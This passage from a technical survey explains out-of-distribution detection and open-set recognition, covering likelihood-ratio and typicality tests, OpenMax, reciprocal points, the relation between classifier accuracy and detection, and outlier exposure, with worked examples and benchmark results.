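Suppose the background of a shirt picture contributes −1,000 to the log-likelihood under both models, while the shirt itself contributes −400 under the main model and −600 under the background model. In a digit picture, the background contributes −500 and the digit −300 under both models. The main model gives the shirt picture −1,400 and the digit picture −800, so the digit looks more familiar. Subtracting the background model's log-likelihood from the main model's gives 200 for the shirt picture and 0 for the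 digit picture, which correctly ranks the shirt as more familiar.

The table shows the AUROC before and after the correction. The image models were PixelCNNs. In the DNA test, the known bacteria came from ten classes discovered before 2011, and the new bacteria came from 60 classes discovered after 2016.

| Familiar and unfamiliar data | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing and digits | 0.089 | 0.994 |
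| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.095 | 0.930 |
| DNA of known and new bacteria | 0.626 | 0.755 |

For the DNA sequences, the ratio also beat the MSP (0.634) and an ensemble of 20 classifiers (0.695). Ren and colleagues tuned the background model on unfamiliar data separate from the final test data, which for the bacteria meant classes discovered between 2011 and 2016. A similar ratio for text compares a fine-tuned language model with its base model.

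Serrà and colleagues proposed a correction for image complexity in 2019. It compares the likelihood with L(x), the number of bits that a general-purpose compressor needs to store the image:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x).

In the Glow experiment, −log₂ p(x) averages about 10,640 bits for a CIFAR-10 image and 7,340 for a house number. If the compressor used 14,000 and 9,000 bits, subtracting those lengths would give scores of −3,360 and −1,660, and the house number would correctly rank as more anomalous. The compressor plays the same role as the background model because it also gives simple images short codes, whatever they show.

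### Testing for typicality

A typicality test rejects an input if its log-likelihood is too far from the average in either direction. The CIFAR-10 model averages 3.46 bits per dimension on familiar images, so the test can reject an image of a house number at 2.39 as *too* likely. The test becomes more sensitive when it averages over a batch of inputs, but Kirichenko and colleagues object that real inputs rarely arrive in batches that are entirely familiar or entirely unfamiliar. They also point out that the test fails if familiar and unfamiliar inputs have similar likelihoods. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* reports very different results for the same pair of datasets with different generative models.

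Another version uses the length of the gradient, ‖∂ log p(x)/∂x‖, which measures how sharply the log-likelihood changes around the input. For a standard Gaussian, this equals the distance from the origin, so it is 0 at the densest point and about 31.6 for typical samples in 1,000 dimensions. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) says this score performs well on several benchmarks, despite criticism of the theory behind it.

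*Density of states estimation* (DoSE), which Morningstar and colleagues proposed in 2021, combines several such statistics. It computes statistics T₁(x), …, Tₖ(x) from a generative model and fits a second density q to their values on familiar inputs. The detector score is −log q(T₁(x), …, Tₖ(x)), which is high if the combination of values is rare. If the log-likelihood is the only statistic, DoSE can reject an input because its value is either unusually high or unusually low.

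All these tests depend on which statistics the designer chooses. Li and colleagues illustrate this with the Gaussian example. The origin has an atypical length, but its coordinates average 0, as expected. The point (1, 1, …, 1) has a typical length, √1000, but its coordinates average 1, which is about 32 standard deviations from the expected average. The designer cannot tell from the density which statistic will separate familiar inputs from the unfamiliar ones that the system will receive.

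### Knowing one of two densities

Li and colleagues argue that even a perfect model of the familiar data lacks part of what a detector needs. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is unfamiliar are

P(OOD | x) / P(ID | x) = [p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)] × [P(OOD) / P(ID)].

The last factor is the same for every input, so the best ranking depends on the ratio of the two densities. A generative model trained on familiar data estimates only p(x | ID).

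In their example, the familiar data follow N(0, 1), a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the unfamiliar data follow N(2, 1). The ratio of the unfamiliar density to the familiar density is e²ˣ⁻², so a larger x is always stronger evidence that a point is unfamiliar. The ratio is about 7.4 at x = 2 and 0.0025 at x = −2. But the familiar density is the same at both points, so a likelihood detector gives them the same score. Its AUROC is 0.86, while the best possible detector reaches 0.92.

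Suppose the model is N(μ, 1) and the designer can choose μ. Setting μ = 0 describes the familiar data perfectly. As μ moves toward −∞, the model describes that data increasingly badly, but detection approaches the optimum because the model's density then decreases with x over almost the whole range of the data.

This example shows that an accurate density can be suboptimal, but the distorted model works only because the unfamiliar data lie to the right. If they followed N(−2, 1) instead, the distorted model's AUROC would be 0.08, while the accurate model's would still be 0.86. A designer who does not know where unfamiliar inputs will lie has good reason to prefer the accurate model.

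Rejecting inputs with a low likelihood is optimal if unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly, since p(x | OOD) is then constant. But whether they are spread evenly depends on how the inputs are represented. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, x² is not, because half of its values fall below 0.25. Changing the representation multiplies the densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs at a point by the same factor, which changes the likelihood but not their ratio. The background model and the compressor can be seen as guesses at p(x | OOD), and they help to the extent that real unfamiliar inputs resemble those guesses.

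Li and colleagues also found a conflict between fit and detection in real data. They fitted the model behind the Mahalanobis detector, a Gaussian for each class, to a ResNet-50's ImageNet features. As they gradually changed the covariance matrix from its estimated value to the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike, the model fitted familiar images less well, but its AUROC against images of other ImageNet classes rose steadily. This experiment used one network and one unfamiliar dataset, and they found elsewhere that the most useful feature directions differ between unfamiliar datasets. The pattern was less regular in a test of RealNVP models of different sizes. The models that fitted CelebA worst were poor at detecting CIFAR-10 images, but beyond a certain point a better fit made detection worse.

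More recent generative models can fail too. Li and colleagues tested a *diffusion model*, which learns to remove noise from images, and used its training loss as the detector score. The model had learned only from ImageNet, but it often reconstructed noisy photographs of textures accurately, and the score was very poor at detecting them. The score did reasonably well on iNaturalist.

They suggest that a model can fit the data in more detail than a detector needs. Suppose half of the training pictures show dogs of 1,000 breeds and half show cats of 10 breeds, with all breeds of each animal equally common. An accurate model gives each dog breed a hundredth of the probability of each cat breed, so dogs look 100 times as unusual as cats. A detector meant to reject other animals should accept dogs and cats equally. A model that records only "cat" or "dog" would accept them equally, but it would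 be useless to an operator who wants to reject new breeds.

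## How can a classifier reject classes it has never seen?

An ordinary classifier divides the whole input space among its known classes, including the parts where it has no training examples. In open-set recognition, the classifier must reject unseen classes while still telling the known ones apart. Early methods therefore confine each known class to a region around its own examples, and some later ones change how the network learns its features. Training an ordinary classifier better can achieve much of the same effect, but researchers disagree about the extent.

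### Open space risk

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, treat a label far from the training data as a risk that the classifier should pay for. The *open space risk* of a class is the share of its accepted region that lies far from its training examples:

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx.

Here f(x) is 1 where the classifier assigns the class and 0 elsewhere. O is the *open space*, the region far from the training examples, and S is a large ball containing both O and the examples. The classifier should minimise this risk plus a weighted measure of its training error. Both terms are necessary because training error alone does not penalise a region for extending into empty space, while a classifier that accepts only a tiny area around one cat has no open space risk but rejects every other cat.

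Suppose the inputs lie in a square 20 units wide, used instead of the ball to keep the arithmetic simple, and the cats fill a 4-by-4 block in its right half. A linear classifier that labels the whole right half "cat" accepts an area of 200 square units. The cats fill only 16 of these, so the other 184 are open space and the risk is 92%.

Scheirer and colleagues' *1-vs-set machine* starts from such a linear boundary, which a support vector machine places between one class and the others. It adds a second, parallel boundary on the far side of the class, then adjusts both to balance open space risk against training error. In the example, it could accept a strip 4 units wide and 20 high, which would reduce the accepted area from 200 to 80 and the risk to 64/80 = 80%.

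The strip limits the region in only one direction. If the square were 200 units wide, the strip would have an area of 800 and a risk of 98%. Later methods bound the region on all sides with a *compact abating probability*, a probability of class membership that decreases with distance from the training data and eventually reaches zero. Accepting only inputs whose probability exceeds a positive threshold then keeps the region finite.

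### OpenMax

The definition of open space risk does not specify how to measure distance, or in which space. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) measures it between vectors of logits instead of images. Its method, OpenMax, replaces the softmax with a version that has an extra "unknown" class. OpenMax needs no examples of that class, unlike an "anything else" class trained on outlier data.

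OpenMax relies on the pattern across all the logits. A photograph of a great white shark usually produces fairly high logits for other sharks and for whales, but low ones for birds and baseballs. An artificial image designed to get a high "shark" score may not reproduce the rest of that pattern.

The system prepares the detector from the training data in three steps:

1. For each class, it averages the logit vectors of the training examples that the network classifies correctly. The result is the class's *mean activation vector*.
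2. It computes the distance from each of these examples to the mean and keeps only the largest distances.
3. It fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to those distances.

The fitted distribution gives a probability

F(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ)/λ)^κ)

for distances d above τ, and 0 for smaller ones. The shift τ, scale λ and shape κ differ between classes, so a class with varied members can have a wider region than a uniform one. F(d) is close to 0 for typical distances and close to 1 for distances beyond the class's most extreme members.

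For a new input, the system multiplies the top logit by 1 − F(d) and adds the amount removed to the logit for an "unknown" class. It can also revise several other high logits, with a smaller effect at lower ranks. A softmax over the revised logits, including the one for "unknown", gives the final probabilities. The system abstains if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

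The table shows these steps for two invented pictures. The mean activation vector for cats is (10, 5, 3), and the Weibull distribution has τ = 2, λ = 2 and κ = 2. Only the top logit changes.

| Step | Familiar cat | Unfamiliar picture |
|---|---|---|
| Logits for cat, dog, rabbit | (10, 3.5, 1) | (10, 1, 0) |
| Ordinary probability of cat | 99.8% | 99.98% |
| Distance from the cat mean | 2.5 | 5 |
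| F(d) | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| Revised cat logit | 9.39 | 1.05 |
| Unknown logit | 0.61 | 8.95 |
| Result | 99.7% cat | 99.9% unknown |

The two pictures have the same maximum logit and almost the same energy score, and the maximum softmax probability (MSP) ranks them in the wrong order. OpenMax separates them because a real cat also partly resembles a dog and a rabbit.

OpenMax also addresses the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks. As an input moves farther from the training data, at least one logit usually grows without limit, so the logit vector eventually ends up far from every class mean.

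Bendale and Boult prove that their method bounds open space risk in the space of logits, but because of feature collapse, the system may still accept many images that look nothing like the training data. They expect their method to miss an image of a hammerhead altered so that the network classifies it as a great white, because the class means do not capture such fine differences. An unknown species of shark can cause the same problem. They keep the threshold on the winning probability because such an input may at least produce low logits.

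### Reciprocal points

OpenMax is applied to a finished network and, as *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) notes, does not improve the network's features. *Adversarial reciprocal point learning*, or ARPL, changes the training. For each class, the network learns a *reciprocal point* in feature space that represents everything outside the class. The probability of the class rises with the distance from this point, so training moves the features of cat images away from the "not cat" point.

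Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, describe a detector that treats an input as familiar if it is far from at least one reciprocal point. For example, if an input's distances from the reciprocal points for "not cat", "not dog" and "not rabbit" are 9, 3 and 2, the system labels it a cat. If the distances are 3, 3 and 2, the input resembles none of the classes and the system can reject it.

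A more elaborate version, ARPL+CS, also generates "confusing samples" to stand in for unseen classes. Training encourages these samples to be equally far from all the reciprocal points, so that no known class scores higher than the others.

### Testing on held-out classes

Researchers on open-set recognition usually split one dataset into known and unknown classes. They might train a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and use the other four as unknown, then average the results over five such splits. In the hardest of the usual tests, 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet are known and the other 180 are unknown. In an ordinary OOD test, by contrast, researchers train one network on all the classes of a dataset and draw unfamiliar inputs from several other datasets.

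Splitting one dataset into known and unknown classes makes it harder for a detector to succeed by recognising a different image style. OOD researchers also often allow methods to train on additional unfamiliar images, while the standard open-set comparison does not.

Some open-set tests still mix in differences besides the new classes. One trains a network on four CIFAR-10 classes and takes the unknown classes from CIFAR-100. Vaze and colleagues give the example of a network trained only on airplanes, cars, ships and trucks that must reject bicycles, bees, porcupines and babies. With so few known classes, it is unclear what should count as a new kind of object, and the network may respond to simple visual differences instead.

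The *Semantic Shift Benchmark* selects unknown classes by how close they are in meaning to the known ones. For ImageNet, it measures this closeness by distance in the dataset's tree of categories, and has an easy and a hard set of 1,000 classes each. Other researchers use the hard set, called SSB-Hard, as a near-OOD dataset. For birds, a new species counts as hard if it shares many of 312 labelled attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast, with a known species.

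The choice of unknown classes mattered more than their number. Moving from the easy to the hard ImageNet set lowered the AUROC by 5 to 6 percentage points, while increasing the number of randomly chosen unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by only about 0.6 points.

### Both kinds of method on both kinds of test

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han) compared methods from both fields on both kinds of test. The table shows average AUROCs for small ResNet-18 networks, with the maximum logit as the detector. The OOD tests use CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and six other datasets as the unfamiliar data. The open-set tests use four different splits of classes into known and unknown.

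| Training | OOD tests | Open-set tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.944 | 0.903 |
| ARPL+CS | 0.951 | 0.923 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.986 | 0.936 |

The order is the same in both columns, so a method from one field can be useful in the other. But outlier exposure, which trains the network to be uncertain about auxiliary images, helped less on the open-set tests. On the Tiny ImageNet split, its AUROC was 0.802, compared with 0.813 for ordinary training.

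The networks' internal activations suggest why the tests differ. In the early layers, which respond to edges and textures, pictures of held-out classes produced much the same activations as pictures of familiar ones, and the two began to differ only in later layers. House numbers already differed strongly in the early layers, although some of that difference disappeared in later ones. An OOD test that uses a second dataset can therefore include differences in edges and textures that are missing when a single dataset is split into familiar and held-out classes.

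The ranking changed on larger datasets. Wang, Vaze and Han trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and on collections of birds, cars and aircraft, and tested them on new classes from the Semantic Shift Benchmark. Ordinary training had the best average AUROC (0.841), followed by ARPL+CS (0.821) and outlier exposure (0.808 or 0.711, depending on the auxiliary images). Outlier exposure had worked well on the small datasets when the auxiliary images resembled the test images, but such images are harder to find for a dataset as varied as ImageNet. On the hard ImageNet set, all of these methods had AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.76.

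They also propose *outlier-aware accuracy*, a measure that takes the classifier's answers into account, for images whose style has changed but whose classes are known. It gives credit for accepting an image that the classifier labels correctly, or for rejecting a shifted image that it would have labelled wrongly. Averaged over all thresholds, outlier-aware accuracy was 0.661 for the MSP and 0.655 for the energy score. The difference is small, but the energy score had the higher AUROC for detecting such shifts (0.781, against 0.755 for the MSP), so a score that is better for detecting a change may not be better for deciding when to answer.

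### Is an accurate classifier enough?

Vaze and colleagues suspected that much of the progress in open-set recognition came from better classifiers rather than better ways of rejecting inputs. They trained a small network with three methods on the standard benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 between its accuracy on known classes and its AUROC for detecting unknown ones.

That figure combines several datasets, which probably makes it higher. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and new digits are fairly easy to reject, while Tiny ImageNet is difficult in both respects. These differences between datasets would produce a correlation by themselves. But Vaze and colleagues also found one on ImageNet alone, across networks with different architectures. It was 0.63 for the easy unknown classes and 0.88 for the hard ones. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99 for both.

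They then improved the training of an ordinary classifier by training it for longer, altering the training images in more varied ways, and using *label smoothing*, which sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100%. The table shows the effect on the AUROC, with the earlier figures taken from previous papers.

| Method | CIFAR-10, earlier | CIFAR-10, improved | Tiny ImageNet, earlier | Tiny ImageNet, improved |
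|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.677 | 0.901 | 0.577 | 0.827 |
| Maximum logit | – | 0.936 | – | 0.830 |
| ARPL+CS | 0.910 | 0.939 | 0.782 | 0.825 |

Most of ARPL+CS's apparent advantage came from comparing it with a poorly trained classifier. When both were trained better, ARPL+CS and the maximum logit averaged within 0.03 percentage points of each other over six benchmarks. Higher accuracy explained only part of the classifier's improvement, since replacing the MSP with the maximum logit also helped on CIFAR-10. On the Semantic Shift Benchmark, the simpler maximum logit had a higher AUROC than a version of ARPL for hard bird species (0.793 versus 0.755), although ARPL was slightly ahead on ImageNet.

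Their theoretical explanation is weaker than these results. A classifier trained with the cross-entropy loss on unlimited data would have accurate probabilities, so they expect a classifier with fewer errors to have more accurate probabilities and to be less confident about new classes. But the training data do not include the new classes, so accurate probabilities for the known classes guarantee nothing about new ones.

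### When higher accuracy stops helping

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested the link between accuracy and detection by applying 21 post-hoc detectors to each of 56 ResNet-50 models, all trained on ImageNet but with different procedures. The unfamiliar inputs came from eight test sets, ranging from similar object classes to handwritten digits and synthetic images.

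Detection improved as accuracy rose to 76.19%, the level reached with the original training procedure, and then declined slightly. The table compares this result with those of Vaze and colleagues. Krumpl and colleagues use Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order of the results, not on whether they form a straight line.

| Comparison | What varied | Correlation of accuracy with AUROC |
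|---|---|---|
| Vaze and colleagues, small benchmarks | Dataset and training method | 0.95 |
| Vaze and colleagues, ImageNet | Mainly architecture | 0.63 (easy), 0.88 (hard) |
| Vaze and colleagues, ResNets on ImageNet | Version of ResNet | 1.00 (easy), 0.99 (hard) |
| Krumpl and colleagues, up to 76.19% accuracy | Training procedure | 0.38 |
| Krumpl and colleagues, from 76.19% accuracy | Training procedure | −0.08 |

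The decline is too weak to show that higher accuracy generally harms detection. Krumpl and colleagues report it as highly significant, but a correlation of −0.08 would not be significant for 56 networks. They presumably counted the results for each combination of network, detector and test data separately, although these are not independent. It is safer to conclude that accuracy above the baseline barely predicts average detection.

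The rising part may also reflect how the networks were trained. Most of the less accurate ones had undergone *adversarial training*, which uses images altered to fool the network. This training lowers accuracy and narrows the gaps between logits, so it could harm detectors that depend on those gaps even if accuracy itself had no effect.

The studies therefore test different things. A larger network with similar training can learn richer features, which help it both to classify known objects and to detect new ones. Krumpl and colleagues hold the architecture fixed, so the higher accuracy of some of their networks comes from training procedures, some of which make the features less useful to a detector. Vaze and colleagues' improvements to their small classifiers can still be real, because those classifiers started from a low level. Krumpl and colleagues also mention a positive correlation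 that Galil and colleagues found across many pretrained networks, but that study used the MSP as its detector and varied the architecture too.

*Mixup*, which trains a network on blends of two images and of their labels, can improve a classifier's accuracy while making it worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Krumpl and colleagues found that such training procedures compress the features and narrow the range of maximum logits, so familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap more. Wang, Vaze and Han had seen a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where Mixup raised accuracy from 95.5% to 95.8% but lowered the maximum logit's average AUROC on the OOD tests from 0.944 to 0.866. On the open-set tests, the AUROC barely changed, from 0.903 without Mixup to 0.907 with it.

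Wang, Vaze and Han also report that the correlation was positive on small datasets but negative on large ones. Their comparison covers only a few training methods, including outlier exposure with different auxiliary images, so it cannot isolate the effect of accuracy either.

The decline also depends on the detector. It was large for ReAct and SCALE, which edit the features in ways that suit the original training procedure, but negligible for GRAM, which uses statistics from several layers of the network. The pairing of network and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than the choice of either alone, and the type of unfamiliar data accounted for 34%. For networks with heavy regularisation or other advanced training, Krumpl and colleagues recommend either using detectors based on distances or feature statistics, such as nearest neighbours, GRAM and the relative Mahalanobis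 distance, or testing the specific network and detector together.

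## Does training on unfamiliar examples teach a model to decline?

Most of the detectors described so far learn only from familiar inputs. *Outlier exposure* also trains the classifier on unfamiliar ones, so it learns to be uncertain when none of its classes fits. This can greatly improve detection, but mainly for inputs that resemble the training outliers. It can also make the classifier worse at labelling familiar objects whose appearance has changed.

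### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2018, usually start with a finished classifier and continue its training on two sets of examples. One contains familiar inputs with their labels, and the other is an auxiliary set of outliers without labels. For a familiar input x with the correct label y, an outlier x′ and K classes, the loss is

L = −log p*ᵧ*(x) − λ (1/K) Σ*ₖ* log p*ₖ*(x′),

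averaged over both sets. The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy. The second is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability, 1/K, for the outlier. The weight λ was 0.5 for images and 1 for text, which Hendrycks and colleagues chose so that accuracy on familiar inputs hardly changed. The detector is still the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

The cat-dog-rabbit classifier from the first section gave an airplane probabilities of 84.4%, 4.2% and 11.4%. If the airplane is a training outlier, the sum in the second term contributes 1.84 before weighting, while the minimum is log 3 ≈ 1.10. Training lowers the cat logit, because the cat probability is above a third, and raises the other two. To do this without becoming uncertain about real cats, the network has to learn features that distinguish cats from airplanes. Ordinary training never required such features, so outlier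 exposure can undo some feature collapse.

The table shows the original results as AUROCs, averaged over several unfamiliar datasets that the networks had not trained on.

| Familiar data | MSP | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.665 | 0.906 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.827 | 0.977 |
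| Questions sorted by type | 0.821 | 0.993 |
| Film reviews | 0.616 | 0.893 |

The text classifiers were small recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, and their outliers were sentences from Wikipedia. Outlier exposure also helped with inputs quite unlike the outliers. For example, training a house-number classifier with ordinary photographs as outliers raised its AUROC for detecting emojis from 0.964 to 0.998.

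A similar method partly corrected generative models that assign higher likelihood to house numbers than to their own training images. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a PixelCNN++ to give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than outliers by a set margin. Its AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers rose from 0.158 to 0.758.

### Choosing the outliers

Artificial outliers worked less well than real ones. When Hendrycks and colleagues distorted images with noise, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other unfamiliar images. ACET, which trains on worst-case noise, had a similar weakness with CIFAR-100. A generative adversarial network that produced images near the boundary between classes raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 0.881 to 0.896, while fine-tuning the same classifier on real outliers raised it to 0.972.

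The variety of the training outliers also mattered. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, increasing the number of CIFAR-100 classes among the outliers from 10 to 30 raised the average area under the precision-recall curve from 78.5% to 85.1%. Using 50 classes gave 85.3%, and more classes barely helped. The number of images mattered less, since 50,000 from a collection of 80 million worked almost as well as larger samples.

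When outliers are too easy to recognise, the network can learn to rely on superficial differences. In the text experiments, it could reduce its loss by relying on formatting differences between the Wikipedia sentences and the familiar text. Detection improved when the researchers processed the sentences to look more like that text. But concentrating on the hardest outliers made detection of noise slightly worse, so a useful set needs outliers both similar to and very different from the familiar data.

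A fair test also requires the training outliers to differ from the test outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues took the training outliers for their CIFAR experiments from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection, after removing every image that appears in the CIFAR datasets. Because those datasets are subsets of the collection, other pictures of the same classes may have remained. A CIFAR-10 network could therefore have been trained on pickup trucks as outliers and then tested on CIFAR-100's pickup trucks.

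Zhang and colleagues apply a stricter rule in OpenOOD v1.5, where the training and test outliers share no classes. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they started with the 800 ImageNet classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet, one of the test sets, and removed 203 related to CIFAR classes. The remaining 597 form the auxiliary set. The first version of their benchmark allowed overlap, which they say turned the task into ordinary supervised classification.

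### Training the energy score directly

Outlier exposure controls only the probabilities. An outlier with the logits (10, 10, 10) meets the training target exactly, because every class gets a probability of one third, but its energy score is 11.1. A familiar picture with the logits (10, 2, 1) has an energy score of 10.0, so the energy score would rank the outlier as more familiar.

The fine-tuning that Liu and colleagues proposed for the energy score sets its level instead. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, writes out the loss, which adds two penalties to the cross-entropy. In terms of the energy score S, they are

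max(0, a − S(x))² for a familiar input and max(0, S(x′) − b)² for an outlier.

If a = 8 and b = 3, a familiar image gets a penalty of 4 if it scores 6 and none if it scores 9. An outlier gets a penalty of 4 if it scores 5 and none if it scores 2. Once every familiar image scores at least a and every outlier scores at most b, the penalties have no further effect. Shah sets a and b to the median scores of familiar and outlier images before fine-tuning, because the typical size of the logits differs between networks.

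### Making outliers from the features

Two other methods need no auxiliary images, because they generate artificial feature vectors near the edges of the known classes. The 2025 paper *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* summarises both. Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS) estimates the distribution of each class's features and draws outliers from its low-likelihood region. If one feature of cats followed a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a sample at 0.5 would look like an ordinary cat, while one at 3.5 could serve as an outlier. Non-parametric outlier synthesis (NPOS) avoids assuming any particular distribution. Distances between neighbouring examples, for instance, can show where a class ends even if its features form an irregular cluster.

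These methods do not require searching for suitable images, but they start from features the network already has. If the network maps dogs into the middle of the cat cluster, outliers at the edge of that cluster do not resemble dogs.

### Results with separate classes for training and testing

The table shows AUROCs from OpenOOD v1.5 for ResNet-18 networks. ImageNet-200 is a subset of ImageNet with 200 familiar classes, and its training outliers come from the other 800.

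| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | MSP | Outlier exposure | VOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near-OOD | 0.880 | 0.948 | 0.877 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far-OOD | 0.907 | 0.960 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near-OOD | 0.803 | 0.883 | 0.809 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far-OOD | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.813 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near-OOD | 0.833 | 0.848 | 0.825 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far-OOD | 0.901 | 0.890 | 0.910 |

Outlier exposure improved near-OOD detection a lot on the two CIFAR datasets, but by only 1.5 percentage points on ImageNet-200, where far-OOD detection became slightly worse. VOS had almost the same near-OOD AUROC as the energy score of an ordinary classifier in all three tests, so its artificial outliers added very little there. On ImageNet-200, NPOS reached an AUROC of 0.945 on far-OOD images but only 0.794 on near-OOD images.

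Zhang and colleagues conclude that training outliers help mainly when the test outliers resemble them. The CIFAR-100 result illustrates this, because the training outliers and one of the two near-OOD test sets both come from ImageNet. Their classes differ, but their images may share details of cropping and resizing that CIFAR images lack. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* warns that networks tend to overfit such differences between datasets. On ImageNet-200, the familiar images and the training outliers come from the same source, so the network cannot rely on these differences, which may be why the gain is so small.

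*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also takes both sets from ImageNet, with 100 familiar classes and 800 outlier classes. Outlier exposure reached an AUROC of 0.858, but the FPR95 was still 69.2%.

*Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes MixOE, which is meant to bring the outliers closer to familiar images by training the model on blends of the two, such as 70% of a familiar image and 30% of an outlier. In OpenOOD v1.5, its near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.887, well below the 0.948 of ordinary outlier exposure.

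### The cost for familiar objects that look different

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the same 597 outlier classes. Detection improved on most of the datasets with new classes, but not on handwritten digits. They attribute this exception to how little digits resemble natural photographs. Outlier exposure lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on pictures of the known classes with covariate shift, including photographs from other collections and images with blur, fog or noise.

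One possible reason is that the loss function trains the network to assign equal probability to every class for a wide range of pictures unlike its familiar ones, and the network may then do the same for a foggy photograph of a dog. The choice of test data may also have contributed. Two of the test collections, STL-10 and CINIC-10, include photographs from ImageNet, as do the training outliers. A network that had learned to treat the look of ImageNet pictures as a sign of unfamiliarity would also be uncertain about an ImageNet dog. This overlap would not explain the worse results on the foggy and noisy CIFAR-10 images.

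The effect on ordinary familiar images is less clear. Li and colleagues report a significant loss of accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues found a drop of less than one percentage point on each of their three datasets. On CIFAR-10, for example, accuracy fell from 95.06% to 94.63%. An operator who checks accuracy only on ordinary test images could therefore miss the larger drop in accuracy under covariate shift.

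### An extra class for everything else

Another approach is to add an "unknown" class, as OpenMax does, but to train it on outliers.

Li and colleagues tested how well a learned "unknown" class generalises. They trained a network on two familiar CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "unknown", then tested it on the remaining classes. The network recognised bottles and cans as unknown but often failed to do so for hamsters and mice. Using a language model to measure similarity in meaning, they found that bottles and cans were close to the "unknown" training classes, while hamsters and mice were closer to the familiar ones.

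With so few classes, the network could succeed in training by learning little more than how to tell porcupines or keyboards from smooth, upright objects. Nothing in its training taught it to tell porcupines from other small animals. The experiment clearly shows how an extra class can fail, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens with thousands of varied outliers.

Shah provides evidence in favor of the approach. The familiar data were photographs of apple leaves, classified as healthy or having one of four diseases. The training outliers were 1,600 varied photographs from classes outside the usual 1,000 in ImageNet, and the test outliers came from three other datasets. The table gives the AUROCs.

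| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, MSP | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| Extra class | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The extra class detected unfamiliar images almost perfectly, although the training outliers were not chosen to match any of the test sets. Accuracy on the leaves, averaged over the five classes, rose from 93.4% to 94.4%. But all the familiar images were close-ups of apple leaves, so almost any other photograph differs from them in obvious ways. Leaves from other crops would be a harder test, and Shah's three datasets include none. The network had also been pretrained on ImageNet, so it already had features for many other objects. The size of the improvement in detection is uncertain too, because Shah gives the baseline's AUROC for flowers as 0.415 in one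 place and 0.58 in another.

Hendrycks and colleagues had found that adding an extra class was less effective than outlier exposure with the usual outputs. Shah's two networks also differed in their starting weights and loss functions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra class.

### What the designer must know in advance

Training on a wider variety of outliers can make detection worse if they include familiar things. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* took the outliers for one set of networks from YFCC15M, a collection of 15 million web photographs. For the easier of two sets of new bird species, the AUROC was 0.883 with ordinary training, 0.792 with scene photographs as outliers and 0.752 with the web photographs. For new aircraft models, the corresponding figures were 0.907, 0.884 and 0.742. Such a large web collection probably contains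 many birds and aircraft, including familiar kinds. The network would then be trained to recognize a kind of bird in one photograph and to treat the same kind as an outlier in another.

The earlier bell-curve example shows how variety can help when the outliers are clean. If all the training outliers lie to the right of the familiar data, the detector does very well when real unfamiliar inputs also lie there, but far worse than chance when they lie on the left. If half of the training outliers lie on each side, the detector learns to flag values far from the centre in either direction, and does fairly well in both cases. Varied outliers thus protect against a wrong guess about where unfamiliar inputs will lie, but the detector does somewhat worse than it would have with a correct, narrower guess.

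Images can vary in far more than two directions, and the outliers have to cover the directions in which real unfamiliar inputs will differ. The designer therefore needs a rough idea of what the system will encounter. That is realistic for an app that identifies apple diseases, where the unfamiliar inputs will mostly be other plants and everyday objects photographed by mistake. It is much less so for a self-driving car, which Li and colleagues cite as a case where the unfamiliar inputs are different each time. The designer also has to decide which changes in appearance the classifier should tolerate and keep pictures with those changes out of the auxiliary set.

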